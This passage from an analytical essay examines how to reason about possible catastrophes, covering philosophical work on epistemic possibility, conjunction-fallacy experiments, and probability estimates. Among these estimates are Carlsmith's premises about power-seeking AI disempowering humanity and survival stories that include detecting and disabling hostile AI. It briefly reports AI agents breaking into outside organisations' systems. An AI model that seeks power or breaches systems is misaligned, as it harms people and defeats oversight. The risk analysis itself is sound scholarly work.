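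Katzav (2023), in *Epistemic possibilities in climate science*, argues that climate scientists neither meet this standard nor need to. On his definition, a claim is possible if nobody knows it to be false and it is consistent with at least approximate knowledge of the basic way things are in the relevant domain, including its laws and mechanisms. In one of his examples, floating ice shelves in Antarctica may melt and expose tall ice cliffs, which could collapse and expose more cliffs behind them. In 2016 two researchers used a simplified model to argue that ice loss from Antarctica, partly through this process, might raise sea level by more than a metre by 2100. Katzav observes that scientists doing such research often accept a possibility after checking it against only part of what they know.

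His definition is easier to satisfy than Betz's, but it still requires more than that a claim hasn't been refuted. Someone who claims that a catastrophe is possible has to show how something like the actual circumstances and laws could bring it about. The RAND team's scenario of a few hundred million tons of potent greenhouse gases is a serious attempt to do this. A scenario in which an AI simply finds some way to kill everyone may be true, but it isn't a serious attempt because it doesn't explain how the AI would do it.

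Dethier (2023), in *Against “Possibilist” Interpretations of Climate Models*, objects that people who speak only of possibilities understate what scientists know. All models simplify. Astronomers learn the speeds of planets from models that treat each planet as a single point, and the simplification does no harm. Climate models from as far back as the 1970s have predicted the relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature quite well. Scientists also use models to work out what caused past warming. They take from the models a "fingerprint" for each factor, the pattern of warming and cooling that it would produce, and then estimate how large the contributions must have been:

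observed change = sum of (each factor's contribution × its fingerprint) + natural variability

If the estimate for greenhouse gases is 0.95, scientists conclude that these gases caused 95% of the warming. Dethier points out that if the models showed only what is possible, scientists could conclude only that the gases possibly did, which is much weaker than what they know.

Katzav replied in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science* that the trouble is not simplification as such. He argues that scientists usually have no independent way to tell what a model's successes imply about its uncertain predictions, because models are the main tool for making such judgements. His example is the collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of ocean currents. Models from about 2010 could produce a collapse this century only if researchers added about ten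 times as much fresh water as had caused past collapses, according to the best estimates. Nobody knew how to correct the forecasts for this error, so it would have been a mistake to call a collapse improbable because few simulations showed one.

Katzav and Dethier each seem right about their own example. Forecasters have checked the effect of greenhouse gases on temperature for decades, so it would be unreasonable to call the result a mere possibility. They have no such record for a collapse of the currents, and claims about unprecedented technological catastrophes are more like that case. But Dethier's warning applies to those claims as well. Physicists have good reasons to think that a particle collider will not turn the Earth into strange matter, and nobody has comparable reasons for dismissing an engineered pandemic. Calling both merely "possible" would ignore this difference. Katzav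 himself thinks that in some cases scientists should rank possibilities by how remote they are.

### Arguing from a mere possibility

Some people go straight from a possibility to a decision. Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls this a mere possibility argument. In its negative form, the argument is that A can lead to B and B should not happen, so nobody should do A. Such arguments are sometimes good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. He should listen to a companion who warns that it could be loaded, even though nobody has any reason to think that it is.

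But anyone can construct such an argument against almost anything. Nearly any action could start a quarrel that grows into a war, and so could the decision not to act. A new chemical might destroy the ozone layer, but a ban on making new chemicals would end the development of new medicines. According to Hansson, people go wrong by considering only the possibilities somebody happens to have raised, or by picking those that suit a view they already hold. He proposed two symmetry tests to guard against this, and later made them one step in a five-step procedure.

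A real fear from the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, shows how the procedure works. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, realised that a nuclear explosion would produce temperatures never before reached on Earth. As Bostrom recounts, Teller worried that the explosion might start a self-sustaining fusion reaction in the air or water, which would have killed everyone. The mere possibility argument would be that a nuclear test could ignite the atmosphere, so nobody should carry one out.

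Hansson's procedure begins with a search for arguments in both directions. If the Americans built a bomb, they might ignite the atmosphere, but if they did not, Nazi Germany might become the only country with nuclear weapons. The search keeps people from considering only the first possibility, which Teller raised, but it does not rule out either one.

The next step is scientific evaluation. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite. Many claims of catastrophe should be rejected at this step. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, would convert all the natural water on Earth into more polywater and destroy life. Its alleged properties were chemically implausible, and researchers soon showed that it did not exist. In Teller's case, a smaller worry remained that the calculation might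 contain a mistake.

A later test shows that this worry was reasonable. In 1954 American scientists predicted that the thermonuclear bomb in the Castle Bravo test would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute, but both did, and the yield was 15 megatons. So competent nuclear physicists could overlook a reaction that mattered, though one error does not show how often they did. The size of the error also matters, because a mistake by a factor of 2.5, as at Castle Bravo, would overturn a safety calculation only if the margin of safety was smaller than that. The worry should therefore be narrowed to the claim that the physicists may have been wrong by more than their margin.

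The third step consists of the two symmetry tests. An argument fails the test of alternative effects if A might also lead to an opposite outcome that is no less plausible than B and at least as important to bring about as B is to prevent. The obvious candidate was preventing a Nazi monopoly. After the calculations, this was much more plausible than the end of all life, but preventing the end of all life was more important. So, strictly speaking, Teller's argument survives. The test has no rule for weighing a more likely benefit against a worse harm, although the Manhattan Project's leaders faced that choice.

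The test of alternative causes is whether a harm at least as bad is just as plausible without A. In 1942 this somewhat weakened Teller's argument. If a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, a German bomb would do it as surely as an American one, so Americans might have given up their bomb without making anyone safer. The argument was stronger again by the first nuclear test, in July 1945. Germany had surrendered, and the Soviet Union would not test a bomb for another four years, so waiting would have given physicists time to check the calculations.

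This test is dangerous when several rivals apply it separately. Each can say that the others will go ahead anyway, and all of them then take a risk that none of them wanted. This could happen in Bostrom's variation on the case, where the physicists put the chance of ignition at 1% and need ten more years of study to settle the matter. Fear of Germany might still lead them to proceed. The remedy is to apply the test to the joint decision as well. If every country had held back, no bomb could have ignited the air. The same applies to an AI developer that defends building a dangerous system by saying that its competitors would build one anyway.

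The symmetry tests can also rule out a warning merely because nobody knows much. Hansson counts an opposite effect as no less plausible when people cannot tell which of the two is more plausible. If all that anyone can say is that AI might cause human extinction, the warning can be countered by saying that AI might prevent extinction, for instance by stopping a pandemic. To get further, both the person giving the warning and the person giving the reassurance have to offer a mechanism or some evidence.

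In the fourth step, Hansson asks how serious the surviving possibility is. His criteria are whether it is novel, whether its effects are unlimited in space and time, and whether it interferes with complex systems in balance. Teller's worry meets all three. The temperatures were new, the effects would have been global and permanent, and every living thing depends on the atmosphere. Polywater would also have met them if it had existed. The criteria identify possibilities that deserve careful study but do not measure how likely those possibilities are.

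The last step, hypothetical retrospection, is to imagine looking back on a decision from each future it might lead to, and to ask whether it would still seem defensible given what people knew when they made it. If the atmosphere had ignited, nobody would have survived to look back, so we have to imagine an outside judge. That judge would condemn people who tested a bomb after a single unchecked calculation, but might excuse them if they had first asked independent physicists to search for errors. A long delay in 1942 would have been hard to defend if Germany had then built a bomb first. A short delay in July 1945 would have been easier to defend, though it too had a drawback, because the war with Japan was still going on.

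The five steps have turned the argument "a test might ignite the atmosphere, so nobody should carry one out" into an argument for checking the calculations, and for waiting while a delay would do little harm. They haven't produced a probability. The test went ahead and the atmosphere did not ignite, as the calculations had predicted. This supports the calculations, but it doesn't settle how much checking they needed beforehand.

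### When "if" turns into "now"

Even careful people can lose track of which parts of an argument are hypothetical. Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, calls one form of this mistake the "if and then" syndrome. A sentence begins with a technology that might one day exist and ends with a consequence that needs immediate attention. By then, the reader has begun to treat the technology as inevitable.

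One of his examples starts from the reasonable claim that if we could ever conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Some people turn this into the claim that anyone who doubts that research will soon conquer ageing is complicit in murder. He also cites a newspaper article from the 2000s that predicted routine memory enhancement and brain implants within 30 years. The journalist argued that this was not far-fetched because it was the most conservative of the scenarios under debate, and apparently did not ask any cognitive scientists.

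The mistake is to leave out one of the probabilities. Suppose a technology has a 5% chance of proving feasible and, if it is feasible, an 80% chance of doing great harm. The chance of great harm is then 4%. Someone who forgets that the technology may not be feasible will argue as if the chance were 80%, which is twenty times too high. Vivid detail about the harm makes this mistake easier to make, because detail tends to make a story seem more probable than it is.

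Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, and that people should not waste it on incredible futures while present technologies need attention. Hansson agrees in the case of brain research, where he thinks speculation about mind reading has drawn attention away from known problems such as changes in patients' personalities after treatment. The argument is strong for a committee with a fixed agenda or a fund with a fixed budget, but weaker for society as a whole, because concern about a distant danger might also increase attention to nearer ones.

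He does not object to every conditional. He contrasts his examples with the statement that the Netherlands will be under water within a few decades if present warming trends continue. In that case, he says, people went on to investigate the "if" by asking whether the trends would continue and whether anyone could stop them. His critique therefore applies to people who assume there will be an uncontrollable superintelligent AI and discuss only what it would do, but not to research on whether developers could control one.

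The "if" in a hypothetical example can also come true. One item on Nordmann's list of speculative concerns was that machines would act more and more independently, and that the law would have to hold them responsible. That concern is no longer remote, because AI agents have broken into the systems of outside organisations. Other items, such as indefinitely long human lives, are still remote. Since an "if" that is speculative today may be neither false nor distant, someone has to keep checking whether it is coming true.

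### Why waiting is not enough

The main reply to Nordmann is that proof of an irreversible harm comes too late to use (the evidence dilemma). Brey (2017) observes that ethicists studying an established technology can use data about actual products and their effects, while those studying an emerging one have only speculative data. Even so, Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn argue in *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support* that decision-makers often have good reason to act before scientists know the probabilities.

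Bostrom doubts that governments could compromise by waiting until a danger is clear and then acting quickly. They need years to negotiate agreements and build institutions, but a blog post explaining how to misuse a published laboratory result might leave them only days. Even during the Cold War, when everyone accepted that nuclear war was a danger, decades of effort brought only limited disarmament.

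This is a good reply to a policy of always waiting, but it doesn't help anyone choose which imagined catastrophe to prepare for. An imagined harm can be irreversible but physically impossible, and two irreversible harms can call for opposite measures. Bostrom's own remedy is an example of the second problem. States would need extremely effective surveillance to stabilise a world with easy nukes, and he acknowledges that this might make lasting oppression more likely. Under the test of alternative effects, the risk of oppression deserves the same scrutiny as the catastrophe that the surveillance is supposed to prevent.

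The burden a precaution imposes therefore matters, and so does the ease of reversing it. In July 1974 biologists voluntarily postponed certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, because nobody knew how dangerous the results might be. At a conference the following February they agreed that they could manage the risks and resumed work with safeguards. They needed very little evidence of danger to justify a pause of about seven months. But Hansson notes that 44 years later some activists still described genetic modification as new and potentially disastrous, against the scientific consensus. A worldwide surveillance system would be far harder to undo than a pause in some experiments, so its supporters would need much stronger evidence than an imagined bomb made of glass and metal.

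## How do detailed scenarios mislead about probability, and how can they be used better?

Each event that a writer adds to a scenario lowers the probability of the whole story or, at best, leaves it unchanged. This is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

A and B can't be more likely to happen together than A is to happen at all, because every future in which both happen is also a future in which A happens. Suppose there is a 2% chance that an AI agent will black out a large city this decade, and a 50% chance that such a blackout would begin with a stolen password. Then the chance of a blackout that begins with a stolen password is 1%. Many readers will still find the version with the password easier to believe, because it explains how the agent got in.

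### Experiments on detail and imagination

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) describe an experiment on 115 professional forecasters at a congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both this suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland in the same year. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few very high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with the invasion. So the forecasters rated the longer story more than three times as likely, although it is a special case of the shorter one.

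No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted himself, and those with the short version may not have thought of Poland. In another experiment in the same paper, the subjects saw both statements. They read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared about social justice, and 85% of 142 students thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. Critics have objected that readers may take "bank teller" in such a list to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. That objection doesn't apply to the forecasters, who had no second statement to compare, so each experiment avoids a weakness of the other.

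People are less likely to judge a detailed scenario more probable than a broader one that includes it when they count cases. Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% of respondents gave a higher figure for the second question. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only about 25% gave a higher number for the second. A forecaster can't count actual futures, but can ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures diplomatic relations break down, and in how many of those an invasion comes first.

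Imagining an event can make it seem more likely even when the exercise provides no new information. Before the 1976 American presidential election, Carroll had some people imagine Gerald Ford winning and others imagine Jimmy Carter winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Each group gave its imagined winner a better chance than the other group did. Both men had a real chance, so the experiment doesn't show how far imagination can raise people's estimates of the probability of something as remote as human extinction. But Sherman and colleagues found in 1985 that people who tried to imagine catching a disease with hard-to-picture symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

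These subjects were mostly students answering a question or two. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reports asking experts to work through detailed scenarios about the future of Canada and Japan, such as ways Quebec might secede or remain in Canada. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 1, which cannot be right, because at most one of the outcomes can occur. The experts who drew on many different ideas, usually the better forecasters, were more prone to this error than those who relied on one big idea, because they could find something plausible in every scenario.

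Rescaling such probabilities so that they add up to 100% again doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose an expert starts with 60%, 30% and 10% for three outcomes, then gives 65%, 45% and 30% after reading a story about each one. The total is now 140%. Dividing each figure by 1.4 gives about 46%, 32% and 21%, so the probability of the least likely outcome has still about doubled. This matters for claims of catastrophe because the catastrophe usually starts with the smallest probability.

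### The branches nobody drew

A set of scenarios can also make people underestimate a risk, because they overlook possibilities the set leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. It had six named branches, such as a weak battery or a faulty fuel system, and a seventh for all other problems. On average, people attributed 7.8% of failures to that last branch. Another group saw the diagram without three of the named branches (the starting system, the ignition system and vandalism). The first group had attributed 39% of failures to those three branches, so the second group should have attributed about 47% to "all other problems", but it attributed 14%.

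Experienced car mechanics also failed to account for most of what was missing from the diagram. They certainly knew that cars have ignition systems, so they failed because the diagram did not remind them. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a branch more total weight when it was split in two. If a workshop lists eight ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and puts everything else under "other technologies", its organizers should therefore expect participants to overestimate the risk from AI, however large or small that risk actually is.

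Weinberg complained that nobody can prove a reactor study's tree of failures is complete, and this is a problem for readers as well as engineers. For AI, nobody has even a rough list of the parts that could fail. Readers of detailed scenarios tend to overestimate the probability of the routes described and overlook the others, and it is hard to know in a particular case which error is larger. If a report describes three unlikely routes to catastrophe and misses the most likely one, its readers may overestimate all three and still underestimate the total probability of catastrophe.

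Detail is still useful because it lets people test a scenario early, but it isn't a reason to believe the scenario. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, gives dates for its events, so people could start checking its predictions within a year. A vague warning can't be proved wrong that soon.

### Carlsmith's six premises

To try to avoid being swayed by a story, a forecaster can split it into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker. He estimated the probability that people will lose control of power-seeking AI systems and that this will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also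 make plans and understand reasonably well what they would gain from having power over people.

Each probability in this table assumes the premises above it are true. The last two columns show how the final result changes if that probability alone is ten percentage points higher or lower.

| Premise | Probability | Running product | Result if 10 points higher | Result if 10 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
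| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% | 5.8% | 4.5% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 20.8% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| Some systems in use seek power with severe effects, such as more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 4.3% |
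| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% (at 100%) | 4.6% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to about 5%. Changing one factor changes the product in the same proportion, so adding ten points to a factor matters most when that factor is low. Raising a factor from 40% to 50% multiplies the product by 1.25, but raising one from 80% to 90% multiplies it by only 1.125.

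No single change in the table moves the result far, but changes in the same direction build up. Raising the first five probabilities by ten points each gives 12%, and lowering them by ten points each gives 1.8%. Hardly anyone could show that the third premise should be 40% and not 50%, so even for someone who broadly agrees with Carlsmith, the argument supports nothing more exact than "somewhere between a few percent and a little over ten". He calls his estimate highly unstable and warns readers not to put much weight on the numbers. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. A modest shift in several premises would be enough to double the estimate, so the change need not reflect a dramatic discovery.

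The table also shows how much a piece of news could change the estimate. Someone who has become certain that such systems are feasible and that companies have strong incentives to build them can replace the first two figures with 100%, which raises the result from 5.1% to 9.9%. On Carlsmith's other numbers, then, certainty on both points doesn't quite double the risk. The rest of the disagreement is about whether developers can control what they build and whether people can contain the failures.

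Open Philanthropy asked other researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. According to *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model, the reviewers' figures imply a median risk of 9.15%. On a curve fitted to the spread of opinion, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17% and about 5% would put it above 27%. Some reviewers rejected the list of premises and so gave no usable answer.

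The makers of the model point out that two experts on AI may give the same event probabilities of 15% and 80%, which would be very unusual for two meteorologists. They hope that a shared model will help, as one did in a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where 20 of 22 organisations agreed on a plan. A model can show two people which premise they disagree about, but they may still be unable to settle it. The fitted curve describes how much the reviewers disagree but doesn't show which of them is right.

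### Do such products come out too low?

Many people who worry about AI think arguments like Carlsmith's produce probabilities that are too low. Yudkowsky calls the mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy", and Carlsmith discusses three ways it might arise.

People may fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. Suppose there are three safeguards and a 50% chance that AI systems are hard to control. If they are, each safeguard has an 80% chance of failing, and otherwise a 20% chance. Each safeguard considered by itself has a 50% chance of failing, and multiplying the three figures gives a 12.5% chance that all three fail. The correct figure is 26%, because once one safeguard has failed, the systems are probably hard to control. The chance that the second fails is then 68%, and if it fails too, the chance that the third fails is about 76%. Multiplying works only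 with these conditional probabilities, which are hard to judge by intuition.

The number of premises can also affect the final probability. A cautious person may be reluctant to give any premise a probability above 90%. Their final probability then can't exceed about 53% with six premises or 35% with ten, even if every premise is nearly certain.

The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For instance, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070. In an online discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a commenter quotes his guess that such cases would add a percentage point or two, but still objects that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that there will be no such disaster, which seemed far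 too high to the commenter.

That complaint is weak by itself. A person who is only 95% confident that a given house will not burn down this year is, if anything, too worried. Whether 95% is a lot of confidence depends on how often claims of this kind turn out to be true, and the two sides disagree about that too. Carlsmith also has some doubts in the other direction. He suspects that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong, and he notes that most of the people he discusses these issues with already worry about them.

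His main defence, in the same discussion, is that refusing to split a claim into parts can hide how many things have to go wrong. This seems right, and the experiments above support it. The forecasters in Istanbul judged an invasion and a diplomatic break together, and their answer was too high relative to the break alone. Estimating every step and multiplying the results is a different task, so the conjunction fallacy and the multiple-stage fallacy can both be real. People tend to overestimate a story's probability when they judge it as a whole, and to underestimate it when they multiply a long list of cautious guesses.

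A forecaster can look for these errors by estimating the same risk in several ways. Carlsmith's appendix restates the argument with fewer premises, and also in a positive form, where he estimates how likely things are to go well. But he tried to make his figures consistent across the versions, so their agreement shows that he is coherent. Agreement between people who each saw only one version would be more reassuring.

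*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* raises a deeper objection, that the report is framed around how humanity can avoid a catastrophe rather than how it can reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. The reviewer thinks this biases everyone's risk estimates downwards, and compares the objection to Nate Soares's complaint that it may be more natural to see the risk as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures is enough to cause a catastrophe. On that view, safety, rather than catastrophe, depends on a long list of conditions all being met.

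### Multiplying over the ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, build an argument closer to what the reviewer wanted. They describe four ways in which humanity could survive AI:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
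- People reliably detect and disable any system that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Any one of these is enough, so humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. The probability of destruction is the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has failed, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives if any coin lands heads. They consider a period of a few thousand years and count near-extinction and loss of human autonomy as destruction, along with extinction, so their figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's figure for 2070.

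If each way of surviving has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. A pessimist who gives each of them 10% gets 66%, and a strong optimist who gives each of them 90% gets 0.01%. These two differ by a factor of nine about each way of surviving and by a factor of 6,561 about destruction. A person who hopes mainly for AI with acceptable goals, and gives the four ways 10%, 20%, 50% and 40% in the order above, gets 21.6%. Someone whose figures for each way range from 5% to 25% should put destruction between about 32% and 81%. (Cappelen and colleagues give 24% for the lower end, but that is the result for five failures, not four.)

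They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%, because anyone who wants a lower figure has to be surprisingly confident. If there is an 80% chance that a scientific barrier or a ban stops AI from becoming extremely powerful, the risk stays below 5% only if the other two ways of surviving together have more than a 75% chance of working. This is a useful challenge to people who dismiss the risk without saying what they expect to happen instead. But it is only as strong as the case against each way of surviving. An optimist with good reasons to think developers can control an AI's goals will not think 75% is too high.

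Both arguments multiply probabilities to get the chance of catastrophe, but doubt lowers the result when it is about Carlsmith's premises and raises it when it is about the ways of surviving. A reader who knows little about AI might give every speculative statement a probability of 30%. For Carlsmith's six premises, this gives a risk of 0.07%. For the four ways of surviving, it gives each a 70% chance of failing, so the risk is 0.7⁴, or 24%, which is more than 300 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues say they want to move the burden of proof to people who are confident of survival. It is reasonable to argue about who should bear that burden, but moving it doesn't provide evidence about AI.

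Missing branches also bias the two results in opposite directions. Carlsmith's list leaves out some routes to catastrophe, so his figure is too low by whatever those routes would add. The list of survival stories may leave out some ways to survive, which would make its figure too high. Adding a fifth way with a 50% chance of working would cut that figure from 6.25% to about 3.1%. Cappelen and colleagues consider several unusual ways, including rescue by aliens, humans who merge with AI, and hostile AIs that keep one another in check, but they treat most of these as special cases of their original four.

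The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects to the assumption that one success is enough. The assumption fits a sudden catastrophe that some agent causes on purpose, but AI might also gradually weaken political, economic and military systems until a shock brings them down together, as years of shrinking reserves left banks unable to withstand the financial crisis. Fairly ordinary AI could do this, so a scientific barrier that stops AI from becoming extremely powerful would not prevent it. If such a barrier has a 50% chance of appearing, and a slow collapse follows in 10% of the cases where it does, this adds 5 percentage points to the 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues could answer that a barrier counts only if it stops AI before even a slow collapse becomes possible. One success would then be enough, but such a barrier would be less likely to appear.

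A sensible check is to calculate the risk from both the routes to catastrophe and the routes to survival, then compare the results. If one person's figures imply very different risks over the same period, at least some of those figures must be wrong, and the person can learn this without waiting for evidence about AI.

### Letting one group write and another group price

In all these calculations, the same person usually reads the scenario and judges how likely it is. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving the writing and the judging to different groups. An agency would write detailed scenarios of AI catastrophes. A separate group of underwriters, the people who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk, would estimate how often each catastrophe would happen and how much it would cost. The agency would then combine their estimates with estimates for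 events that have happened, publish the result and write another scenario.

The proposal sorts events into three classes. Some have occurred, some have not occurred but somebody has imagined them, and some are known, as the paper puts it, to God alone. An event can move from the third class to the second when a writer imagines it, and to the first when it happens, but it cannot move back. People who rely on history alone see only the first class, so they are prone to what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst thing on record. A town makes this mistake when it builds its flood wall only as high as the worst flood so far, since that flood was higher than every flood before it.

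Insurers already estimate losses from events that have never happened. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act requires American insurers to estimate their losses from imaginary attacks. In one, a car bomb explodes at 11 in the morning on a particular street corner in Atlanta and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the northeast. The insurers estimate the damage to property, the cost of interrupted business and the medical claims of workers in the area.

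The government mainly asks insurers what the Atlanta bomb would cost, but Carpenter and colleagues also want to know how likely such an event is. Likelihood is harder to estimate, and scenarios distort people's estimates of it. Insurers can work out the cost from things they already know, such as which buildings they cover and what it costs to decontaminate one. They have much less evidence about the frequency of an attack that nobody has carried out, and still less about that of a catastrophe caused by AI. The Atlanta bomb is also a local event, and no insurer has experience of losses widespread enough to destroy the insurance industry itself.

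Detail helps an insurer estimate the cost of an attack, which depends on where the bomb goes off and which way the wind blows, but it makes estimates of probability worse. The probability of a bomb at a particular corner at a particular hour is practically zero, and people given the full story are likely to estimate it too high. Carpenter and colleagues favour rich scenarios but leave open which details are enough to estimate from. The conjunction rule suggests asking for the frequency of a whole class of events, such as any radiological attack on an American city, and using the detailed story only to estimate costs. Insurers would then need several stories from the class, including mild ones, because the average attack may be much less destructive than the one that makes the best story.

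The sum itself is simple. Leaving aside small, gradual losses, which the exercise ignores, it is:

expected yearly loss = (frequency × average cost of observed events) + (frequency × average cost of imagined events)

An analyst who uses observed history and does no organised speculation might still happen to think of an imagined event, with a probability that Carpenter and colleagues call π. On average, the analyst underestimates the total expected loss by (1 − π) times the expected loss from the imagined events. Suppose observed AI incidents cost $2 billion a year, and underwriters expect an imagined attack once in 200 years at a cost of $500 billion. The attack adds $2.5 billion a year to the expected loss, for a total of $4.5 billion. If π is 0.2, the analyst includes on average only $0.5 billion a year for the attack and estimates a total of $2.5 billion, which is $2 billion too low.

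However, it is too low only compared with the underwriters' figure. If the attack would happen once in 2,000 years, it adds $0.25 billion, and the true total is $2.25 billion. An analyst who ignored the attack would then be off by $0.25 billion, and the underwriters would be off by nine times as much. The model excludes such an overestimate on average, because it assumes that the underwriters' errors about cost cancel out and that their frequencies are correct. But Tetlock's results with experts suggest that people who have worked through a detailed scenario tend to err in one direction.

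Carpenter and colleagues recognise this danger and consider a case in which overanxious underwriters overestimate a catastrophe so badly that a regulator bans or delays AI without good reason. This is most likely in their model's early rounds, when few other estimates dilute the bad one. In a more hopeful case, the writers are anxious but the underwriters are calm and lower the estimated frequency. The division of labour makes this possible because the underwriters have no stake in a story they did not write. But they still have to read it, and Carroll's subjects changed their estimates just from imagining outcomes in which they had no stake.

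The proposal helps more clearly with missing branches, because every new scenario reminds underwriters of something they might have overlooked, as the full diagram reminded people of the ignition system. A good scenario also includes a point at which somebody could have stopped the catastrophe, so it can be useful even if nobody trusts its estimated probability. In one example, a terrorist uses AI to make a nerve agent and attacks the New York subway. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that a suspicious request to an AI system could trigger checks on laboratories before the attack. Writers may keep producing variations on familiar disasters, so the paper recommends varied teams. It also recommends keeping some scenarios secret, because a hostile AI could read the published ones and choose a method nobody had prepared for.

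Carpenter and colleagues have so far shown the gain only in their mathematical model. They report no trial in which underwriters priced AI scenarios and proved more accurate than analysts who used history alone, and they say the best way to find out whether the process is worthless is to try it. A trial could copy the Istanbul design, with one group of underwriters pricing a bare description of an event and another pricing the same event with a full scenario attached. For cyberattacks and other losses that happen every year, the organisers could then compare both groups' estimates with the claims insurers paid.

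## How can a rate be estimated for something that has never happened?

Dividing the number of past cases by the number of years gives a rate of zero for any event that has never happened. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but few people would conclude from those 81 years that the chance of nuclear war next year is zero. Statisticians have several ways to get a more sensible figure from such a record. The three best known all treat the years as independent trials with the same chance of war in each.

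### Three figures from 81 quiet years

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the oldest of them in the eighteenth century. Laplace's rule of succession starts from a prior on which every yearly chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After s events in N years, the chance of an event next year is

(s + 1) / (N + 2)

With no nuclear war in 81 years, the estimated chance of one in a given year is 1/83, or about 1.2%. This estimate uses a prior that has the same effect as adding two imaginary years to the record, one with a nuclear war and one without.

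Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, preferred a prior that gives more weight to chances near 0 and near 1. He wanted people to reach the same conclusions whether they worked in probabilities, in odds or on some other scale. His prior adds only half a year of each kind:

(s + ½) / (N + 1)

The Jeffreys prior gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%. Laplace and Jeffreys were both trying to express ignorance, but their estimates differ by a factor of about two.

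The "rule of three" needs no prior because it finds how high the yearly chance of nuclear war could be before 81 years without one would be surprising. If the chance is p each year, the probability of N years without a war is (1 − p)ᴺ, or roughly e⁻ᵖᴺ. That falls to 5% when p × N is about 3, so the 95% upper bound is 3/N. For nuclear war it is 3/81, or 3.7% a year, which is a ceiling rather than a best guess. A stricter test uses a higher confidence level, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends for small medical trials. At 99%, the ceiling rises to 5.7%.

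Drug companies use the rule of three for side effects that never appeared in their trials. If none of 300 patients had a seizure, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 300, or 1 in 100. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make a side effect look more common than it is. A drug that causes one seizure per million patients would get the same upper limit of 1 in 100 if no seizures occurred in a trial of 300 people. Estimates for nuclear war have the same problem, and researchers can't get more years of data except by waiting. It would take 3,000 years without a nuclear war to lower the upper limit to 0.1% a year.

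### How much the prior is doing

A small yearly probability becomes a large one over a long period. Under Laplace's rule, after N years without an event, the chance of at least one in the next m years is m / (N + 1 + m). For nuclear war over the next century, this is 100/182, or about 55%. The record contains no nuclear wars, and much of this alarming forecast comes from the prior.

According to *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an online post, the rule usually exaggerates the chance of unprecedented events, because it leaves out whatever people already knew at the start. It would have given a 50% chance of nuclear war in 1950, the first year after two countries had the bomb. The post suggests choosing a more reasonable chance for the first year, 1/M, from the history of similar events, such as all-out wars between the two most powerful countries. After N quiet years the estimate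 becomes 1/(N + M). (The post writes N + M + 2, which makes almost no difference here.)

The table shows what four priors imply after the same 81 years without a nuclear war. The last column shows how likely someone with each prior would have considered that outcome at the start.

| Prior | First year | Next year | Next century | 81 quiet years, judged in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 50% | 1.2% | 55% | 1.2% |
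| Jeffreys | 50% | 0.6% | 33% | 6% |
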